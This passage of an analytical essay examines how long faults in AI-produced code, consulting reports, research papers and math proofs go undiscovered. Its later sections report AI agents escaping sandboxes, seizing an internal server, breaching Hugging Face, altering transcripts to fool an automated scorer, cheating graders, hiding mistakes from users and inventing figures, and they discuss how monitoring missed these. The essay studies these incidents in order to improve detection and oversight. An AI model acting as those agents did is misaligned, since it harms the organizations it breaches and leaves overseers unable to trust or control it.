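The other reading is that silent faults increased but hadn't surfaced. If flaws in this code take as long to find as those in Android, people would repair fewer than 2% of them within 14 days, so the number of flaws could double with almost no effect on the follow-up test. The test isn't very precise for quick fixes either. Its published *p*-values imply a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, and the excess of agent fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?* is only about 1.7 points over 30 days, so the test could have missed the same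 excess at this company. The test also counted only fixes by the original author.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and they acknowledge that their short-term measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems. Their data can't show which of the two readings is right for silent faults.

The change in review may also affect delay less than it affects the number of hidden faults. Suppose a review with comments catches 60% of silent faults, nothing else catches any before the merge, and use exposes the rest after an average of 200 days. The fall in commented reviews from 39% to 21% would then raise the mean delay from 153 days to 175. But if the fault rate per change stayed the same, each developer would let through about 2.4 times as many silent faults, mostly because of the extra output. The 60% and the 200 days are invented, and good automated review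 would reduce both effects.

### Equal difficulty and young code

None of these studies shows that faults in AI-written code take longer to discover than faults in human code of equal difficulty. The closest comparison in *Will It Survive?* matched agents' changes with human changes of the same type in the same project, such as bug fixes with bug fixes. The agents' lines were still 13% less likely to change at any given moment (interval from 1% to 22%). But two bug fixes can differ greatly in difficulty, and the study measured when lines changed, not when faults were discovered.

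Task difficulty matters because people choose which work to give agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that human bug fixes follow AI commits less often than chance would predict. It attributes this to developers using these agents mostly for bug fixes and maintenance. If that work is easier or safer, a low fault rate is weak evidence of how well agents would do other work.

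Liu and colleagues' method could provide a fairer comparison. Researchers could run the same analysis programs on human and AI commits of similar size and purpose, from the same projects and months. They could then compare the share of each kind of problem that developers had removed after 30, 180 and 365 days. This would miss problems that the programs can't detect, but it would count problems that nobody had repaired.

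Without such a count, censoring can hide even a large difference in delay. More than half of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked were less than three months old. Suppose people and agents each introduce 1,000 silent flaws on the same day, and the human ones last 883 days on average, as in Android, while the agents' last twice as long. After five months, developers would have repaired about 156 of the human flaws and 81 of the agents'. The repaired flaws would have lasted an average of 73 days in human code and 74 in agent code. A researcher who saw only the repairs would conclude that agents produce about half as many flaws and that people discover them just as quickly.

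## How long faults survive in research and expert reports

Using software exposes some of its faults, but a false claim in a research paper or a consultant's report can stay there for years without breaking anything. In the single-fault model, *u* is close to zero for such work, so discovery depends almost entirely on whether somebody who can recognize the fault happens to read the page it is on. Reports also have no equivalent of git blame, so the dates have to come from letters, emails and news stories, one case at a time.

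### Invented sources in two Deloitte reports

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalize welfare recipients. The final report cost about A$440,000 and is dated 4 July 2025. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explains that the faults entered the report in the final stage of preparing it. Staff gave AI tools the source list and the draft footnotes, and asked them to complete the citations according to a style guide. They also had AI shorten a summary of a court case. People reviewed the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

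The client also looked at the footnotes. An official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve problems on 1 July, nine of them broken links and three concerning page numbers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released the email. Someone had evidently tried the links in the footnotes, but the four doubtful sources listed in Deloitte's letter had no links.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the fakes by reading the report. He told Accounting Times that he was in no doubt, because "I work in the area and I know my colleagues' work". Recognizing the first one took him almost no effort. On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about the four sources and published its story, so the fakes were discovered at most seven weeks after the date on the report. Outsiders may have had even less time to find them,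 depending on when the department published the report. Fortune (2025) says July, but aggregoctt's *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report*, an anonymous repost of a news story, says August.

More errors surfaced after the first discovery. Five days later the journalist wrote again, because the report quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. In three places, the report's citation for the case led to an unrelated migration case. Deloitte's own review found more errors, and the department checked the footnotes line by line, marking each source "accurate" or "review required". Some of the marked errors could easily be human, such as two authors with their first names swapped. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) has since had two corrected versions,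 published on 3 October 2025 and, seven months after the original, on 3 February 2026. In its apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a similar case in Canada. In May 2025, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page Deloitte report on health care, which cost nearly $1.6 million. On 22 November the Independent, a local news outlet, revealed that the report cited papers that don't exist. One listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author, but she said she had worked with only three of the six other people named. Deloitte Canada says it used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stands by the report's recommendations.

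That delay was six months, although these citations were probably no harder to check than the Australian ones. More likely, the faults took longer to find because nobody like Rudge read the Canadian report early on. News of the Australian refund in October may also have given people a reason to check it.

### Citations that passed peer review

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences, and at least three reviewers read each submission. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues report at least 100 invented citations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, from The Decoder, counts 51 affected papers and Fortune (2026) counts 53. Either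 count is about 1% of the papers scanned. Some citations blended the titles and authors of several real papers, while others named a nonexistent author or gave a web address that led nowhere.

The conference took place in November 2025 and Fortune published the finding on 21 January 2026, so the fakes had been public for about two months. The reviewers had missed them before that.

Looking up a citation takes perhaps a minute, so a paper with 60 references would take an hour. That's little work compared with almost any other check on a research paper, but it isn't clearly anybody's job. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments without verifying every line, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The theory predicted that people check less when checking takes more effort, but in these cases people skipped a check that took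 very little, probably because they assumed that a cited paper exists. That was reasonable as long as authors copied their references from papers they had in front of them.

Faults surface sooner when someone has the job of looking for them. ACL (2026), which runs a leading computational linguistics conference, says its reviewers spotted many nonexistent references and it rejected those submissions outright. A final check of the accepted papers then found over 100 more that cited nonexistent literature. GPTZero found 50 invented citations in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR 2026.

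### What specialists saw in two AI-written papers

A search engine can expose an invented citation, but not a badly designed experiment. Kirgis and colleagues studied faults of the second kind. They took the central research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented graphics processors and full web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

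The agents did all the engineering without human help. They debugged machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Both reviewers rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Anyone could have seen that the writing was dense and that one paper had almost no figures, but other faults took knowledge of the field to spot. One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has lost accuracy because the new data differ from the old. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal could outperform methods that ignore the model's internals. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though a careful outsider might have objected to it too.

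In its paper, the agent also recommended its own detector and reported that it beat the best existing methods. The main text and an appendix described the detector differently. Nguyen recognized one description as an exact copy of a published method and the other as a fraction of a different published method. He also asked why the agent had written its own version of a rival method when the original code was public. That choice left the comparison in doubt. On a standard scale where guessing scores 0.5, the new detector scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data.

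The other question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality by adjusting its weights. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical ones. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this was potentially circular, because a model can pick up the vocabulary without changing in any deeper way. The agent also failed to produce certain harmful behaviors. Africa knew from experience that these are hard to elicit reliably, and thought the agent's small, homemade training sets were largely responsible for the failure. A reviewer without that experience might have found the same result reassuring.

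Kirgis and colleagues explain that they could study only two papers because each review of this kind takes an expert days, even though these experts had already spent months on the same questions.

Most of the faults seem to have been errors rather than misbehavior. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or distorted experiments to make their conclusions more attractive, and Nguyen praised the honesty of the paper he rejected. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five cases. Greenblatt described a worse record for his own research tasks, although the agents in this study knew that experts would grade their work.

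The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures.

The study shows that the best-qualified people can find such faults within days if they look. It doesn't measure how long faults normally go undiscovered, because the experts were waiting for the papers. An ordinary reviewer has a few hours and may know less about the subject. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A better-written paper with the same flaws could get through review, and the flaws would then remain until somebody with Nguyen's or Africa's background read it closely.

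### Faults that the paper doesn't show

Even that reader would miss some faults, because the evidence isn't in the paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examines four such faults in "AI scientist" systems, which carry out research projects and write them up. A system may test its method on an unsuitable benchmark, let test data leak into training, report only the measures that make its results look good, or try many versions and report only the best one. The study used a language model to look for these faults, first with the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

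| Fault | Faulty cases flagged, paper only | Sound cases flagged, paper only | Faulty cases flagged, with logs and code | Sound cases flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Reporting only the winner | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

When the detector had only the paper, it flagged sound work more often than faulty work for two of the four faults, so its verdicts on those two were useless. It did much better when it also had the logs and code, but it still raised many false alarms.

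The study tested only a language model, so a human specialist might have done better given only the paper. But if a system ran twenty experiments and wrote up one, even a specialist couldn't recover the other nineteen from the manuscript. Discarded experiments are easier to recover in AI research, because an agent's logs usually include them, while a human researcher may leave no record of them. The logs help only if they are available and somebody reads them.

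### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Checking a mathematical proof can take a lot of work, even though a proof is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to verify it. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models make mistakes no human who understood the words would make. The New York Times article *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026) reports that by June, journal editors were complaining about a flood of plausible AI-generated proofs with errors that mathematicians found hard to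 detect.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without a Lean proof might contain errors.

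OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others.

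OpenAI says its own internal audit found the error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, the company was still checking the manuscripts when it published them. The delay was also longer than it looks, because the error had existed since the model wrote the proof, and nobody outside the company knows when that was.

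In late November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expected errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. If the 42% applies to the 372 groups, about 216 groups lack Lean proofs. OpenAI says the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which would come to 27 days for all 216. If an expert needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take 18 years of work. The month is an assumption, and it may be too short for a major result.

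Some of the papers are also hard to read, which makes faults in them harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. If many experts give up on a proof before they can confirm it or find a fault, the lack of further withdrawals is weak evidence that few errors remain.

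### What a Lean proof settles

A Lean user writes the definitions, theorem statement and proof in a formal language. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. If the check succeeds, the formal statement follows from those axioms and definitions, and the reader doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof or even understand the argument. This removes most of the work of checking a long proof.

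The check doesn't cover whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone claims that there is a number that stays the same when you subtract five from it. This is false in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and any subtraction that would go below zero gives zero by convention. So 0 − 5 = 0, and Lean will accept a proof of the claim. The problem is immediately clear to a person who knows the convention, but not to someone who reads only the English description and the word "verified".

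The same can happen in advanced mathematics if a definition is slightly too broad, or if a theorem's conditions contradict each other so that it applies to nothing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) also warns about added axioms and shortcuts. It comments on an August 2026 release in which all ten results had formal proofs. OpenAI accepted responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

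A specialist therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but these may be only a few pages instead of several hundred, so checking them is much less work.

A related fault turned up in OpenAI's best-known proof. On 8 September 2026 the company released a written solution and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed on 6 October that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code represents a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

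If Hansen is right, the mismatch doesn't invalidate the result. But for four weeks, anyone who trusted the written argument because of the Lean proof was relying on a check of something else. It took a research team to discover this, even though the problem is among the most famous in mathematics and many people were studying the solution.

In another announcement, on 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had proved a long-sought result in Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Outsiders can't check the 1,147-page proof for faults because OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

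### How long human faults last

Faults in human research can last for years. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retracted articles in the PubMed database and found an average of 33 months between publication and retraction. The average was 24 months for articles published after 2002 and 50 months for older ones. Journals may have become faster, but the average for recent articles would be shorter anyway, because those that take many years to retract were not yet in the data. Time to retraction also includes the journal's investigation, so faults were discovered sooner than these averages suggest.

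In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a study claiming that ChatGPT substantially improves students' learning. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that the publisher retracted it about a year later over doubts about its reliability, after other papers had cited it hundreds of times.

Benchmarks, the test problems that researchers use to measure AI systems, are another useful comparison because experts write or screen them and many people use them. Human developers screened the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified for quality before its release in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems that mathematicians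 wrote for it. In June 2026, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Both corrections came about a year and a half after release, despite constant use. Using a test is a poor way to find errors in its answer key, because those errors look like the model's mistakes. Researchers saw the evidence and had a ready explanation for it, like the engineer who attributed the low record count to duplicates. Stronger models probably helped, since people have more reason to suspect the test when a capable model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer.

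### Whether AI work is slower to correct

| Work | Made public | Fault found or corrected | Longest possible delay | Who found it and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | July or August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 7 weeks | An academic who recognized fake titles |
| Deloitte, Canada | May 2025 | 22 November 2025 | 6 months | A local news outlet's investigation |
| NeurIPS papers | November 2025 | January 2026 | Nearly 3 months | A company with a citation checker |
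| Navier–Stokes proof | 8 September 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 4 weeks | A research team that compared code and paper |
| Three OpenAI manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 1 day | OpenAI or outside experts |
| Human study of ChatGPT | May 2025 | By May 2026 | About 1 year | The publisher retracted it after others raised concerns |
| SWE-bench Verified (human) | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | An OpenAI audit |
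| FrontierMath (human) | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 months | Corrections by Epoch AI |

In this small collection, people found the faults in AI work sooner than those in human work. The faults that took the most work to check also didn't last longest. A reader could have exposed the Canadian citations with a few searches, but they lasted six months. The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof lasted four weeks at most, though it took a research team to find.

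How much attention a work gets explains this better than cost does. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected right away. GPT-5 had only found existing papers he had missed. The mistake was in how people described the model's work, but the case shows how fast correction can be when the right specialist is already watching. Few people are likely to be watching for errors in a 526-page report on health care in one Canadian province.

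The table can't show that AI work is generally corrected faster, because the faults in it differ too much. An invented citation is unusually easy to prove once somebody suspects it, whereas a retraction may depend on raw data that only the authors have. After one day, OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of its 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, compared with 42% of the FrontierMath problems after 19 months. This difference doesn't show that the manuscripts are more reliable. A fair comparison would need human and AI papers from the same field and months, with similar faults and equally interested readers.

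Censoring also affects the table, because AI research output is new. If faults in AI-written papers take 33 months on average to discover, like those in the retracted human articles, and the daily chance of discovery is constant, people would find only about 17% of them in the first six months.

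## Dated incidents involving AI agents

Agents leave timestamped logs, which research reports usually lack. After several incidents in 2025 and 2026, companies or outside investigators published dates from such logs. These dates often show how much of a delay came before discovery and how much came after.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | When others were told | What made it visible |
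|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deletes a user's live database | July 2025 | The user, while working with it | July 2025 | The data was gone |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | Probably October 2025 | OpenAI, 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 | Probably a search of old records |
| Data exposure at Meta | March 2026 | Meta, within two hours | March 2026 | Exposed data |
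| Anthropic models breach outside organizations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents fill a disused German wiki with posts | Spring 2026 | OpenAI, weeks before September | 4 September 2026 | The wiki's edit history |
| A Google model causes a breach during a test | May 2026 | Google, by September | September 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents message each other and reach the internet | From 12 May 2026 | An OpenAI team, late May | August 2026 | Staff saw an agent doing it |
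| An OpenAI agent accesses a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, but accounts of the date differ | 10 September 2026 (government) | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal server | 26 June 2026 | OpenAI, 5 July | August 2026 | The server stopped working |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 16 July and 21 July 2026 | The intrusion itself, then matching credentials |

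### From the first message to Hugging Face

In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing unreleased models in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep many of the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents could install software packages through an internal server called Artifactory.

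In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent left a note on that server asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw some instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

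On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator rights on the server. The next day, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network scanning. The responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and worked out that agents were using the server as an improvised message board. But the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

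Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had administrator-level control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement server, which also wiped the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and they had a new message board by that afternoon.

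The intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught and contained it, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

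OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert shortly after noon UTC on 19 July, about unusual activity on the company's own network. Nothing in the alert indicated that Hugging Face was involved. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had found OpenAI's server name. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

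Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days of its start because the attack was on systems it was defending, but it couldn't trace the attack to a model. For the next week, OpenAI had the agents' logs but didn't know they contained evidence of the attack. It connected the intrusion to its own agents nine days after it began.

### Four possible dates of discovery

It is harder to say when OpenAI discovered the agents' unsanctioned messages, because different people knew different things.

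| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | About 14 |
| 27 June | Responders had linked an alert to the board, but let the evaluation continue | 46 |
| 5 July | Responders had found the takeover of the server, but their leaders didn't know about the board | 54 |
| 20 July | Staff had connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face | 69 |

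In May, the team had seen activity it knew was disallowed, so discovering individual cases took about two weeks for the messages and at most a few days for the internet access. Discovering the pattern took longer. As late as July, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know that many agents were cooperating, or why it mattered.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges this gap between the team and the leaders, and the technical report concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The responders' decision on 27 June seems the clearest example, since they had an alert and a largely correct explanation two weeks before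 the intrusion.

This account of who knew what comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behavior, but their work was not meant to cover OpenAI's own investigation process.

The server takeover also shows that a visible failure can speed up discovery. The agents had administrator rights for nearly nine days before anyone opened a security incident. The server kept running for eight of those days, and staff discovered the takeover within a day after it stopped working.

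Late discovery gave the agents time to do more. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI was also slow to correct the problem. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

### OpenAI's claim about its present monitoring

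Before the incident, OpenAI had used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of some of its agents, mainly those its staff used for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training runs and evaluations. OpenAI claims that if the current system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first extracted internal information from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, so the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. OpenAI is therefore claiming that the delay would have been at most about 52 hours, instead of the actual eleven and a half days.

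That would be a large improvement, and it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead anyway. But OpenAI is testing the system on an incident it has already studied, and it used hindsight from its reviews to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. The system might do worse on misbehavior nobody has described yet, and its value also depends on how often it would have raised false alarms.

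An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, far earlier than the alert OpenAI now says it would have had. A new rule may therefore matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Previously, the evaluation continued unless responders decided it should stop.

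### How much there was to read

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work needed to reconstruct the attack. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI working with those messages and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts.

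The investigators couldn't read all the material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. This analysis and the experiments together used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The investigators initially thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage of one of the agents' projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

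Noticing an incident, however, takes much less work than reconstructing it. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who opened five at random would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of finding at least one that concerned the attack. Many messages were strings of jargon and agents' names, so a reader might have needed more than five to recognize that something was badly wrong, but it would still have taken only minutes.

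In the single-fault model, a review was likely to catch the fault, but there were almost no reviews. This fits both Hubinger's view that people could still understand what models were doing if they looked and the warning that delays can grow simply because nobody looks.

Concealment doesn't seem to explain the delay, although some of the agents tried to hide their conduct. They researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they believed an automated scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

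The investigation led OpenAI to review millions of training and evaluation records, where it found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. The automated grader rewarded the copy, which made the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI had the records all along but found the trend only after another company had suffered a breach.

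### A file uploaded in October and found in May

Two months after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced a policy for publishing such cases, along with six reports. One of the reports describes an incident that appears to have taken longer to discover than any other in the table.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an unreleased model that had to list the names and identification numbers of lakes larger than five million square meters. The model found the correct answer by running a program, but it also needed a web source to cite, so it uploaded a file to the internet. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May 2026.

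The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a model that, during a citation test in October 2025, uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and then tried to cite it. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters story, confirms that the earliest of the six cases dates from that month.

These are very probably the same incident, since the motive and the method match. If so, discovery took between 206 and 236 days, depending on the day in October. Disclosure took another 114 days.

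The model's list of lakes was right, but the model misbehaved in how it tried to support the list. Somebody had to look at the model's actions to find this, because checking the answer would not have exposed it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the attempt to use the file as a citation failed, so even the citation might not have led a reader to it.

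OpenAI discovered at least one other of the six cases on the same day in May. In that case, a model asked for earnings figures for a California county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures, and invented some. Because the two cases are unrelated, the shared date suggests that OpenAI was searching its records for misbehavior. If so, how long each case went undiscovered depended mostly on when the search began.

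OpenAI made the other two dated discoveries. On 9 July, it found models leaving themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users, and on 9 August, it found a model inserting unrelated instructions into its summaries of a task. It published these findings 69 and 38 days later, respectively. Hürriyet Daily News reports that models often followed the instructions to hide mistakes. A user who saw only the final answer would therefore have had little reason to suspect anything.

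All the reports came out on one day, so cases discovered later had shorter disclosure delays. The decrease from May to August therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI became faster at disclosing them.

### When the company knows and the public doesn't

When news coverage suggests that AI misbehavior took a long time to discover, the delay was often in disclosing it. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 agent posts there and published their findings on 4 September. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

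By then, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters investigation described in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior the company had already reported. CNA reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties reported them.

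The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so although the thousands of strange posts were public, the site had almost no users to see them. On a busy website, regular users would probably have complained within hours.

Other developers also reported incidents late. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), so the earliest breach could have gone undiscovered for three to four months at most. Google confirmed in September that a similar breach had occurred in May. Meta disclosed one in August and blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access during a security evaluation, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue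 AI agent incidents* (2026). The time between each breach and its announcement is only an upper limit on how long it took to discover.

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance program, on 18 June, and the government learned of it twelve weeks later, on 10 September. OpenAI must have discovered the access sooner, but accounts differ on when. Both accounts could be right if they refer to different stages of discovery, as with the message board, which one team had seen in May and the company's leaders understood in July.

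OpenAI's framework should shorten disclosure delays. Employees can flag a possible incident, and senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it. The company says it will publish reports before it has finished investigating or fixing the behavior, and an incident qualifies even if it caused no harm and doesn't establish a wider pattern. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, already sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, according to The Next Web, but a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit either category well.

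Neither policy does much to speed up discovery, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't recognized. A deadline that starts at discovery could even make staff slower to call something an incident. A deadline that also covered unresolved alerts would make that kind of delay harder.

### The search through old records

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching its records for other things its agents had done. The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*, another Reuters report, puts the material at about 50 petabytes. A program scanning a gigabyte per second would take about 19 months to read it all once. OpenAI can divide the work among many machines, but people still have to judge what the machines flag. The company said the review would take months.

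TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. OpenAI says that in some cases its models used internet access in unintended ways or lacked restrictions that, in retrospect, they should have had, so the figure is not a count of breaches. It described the Hugging Face intrusion as still the most severe incident it had found.

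This kind of review reduces censoring, but it also raises the average recorded delay, even though the agents' conduct hasn't changed. The number of notifications is also hard to interpret because it depends on both how much the agents did and how far the search has progressed.

A log review can find only what was logged and what the searchers recognize. It works best for actions that leave a distinctive trace, such as contacting an outside website. An agent that skipped part of its assigned work without reporting it might leave nothing that stands out in 50 petabytes of logs.

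### Deletions, exposures and an email

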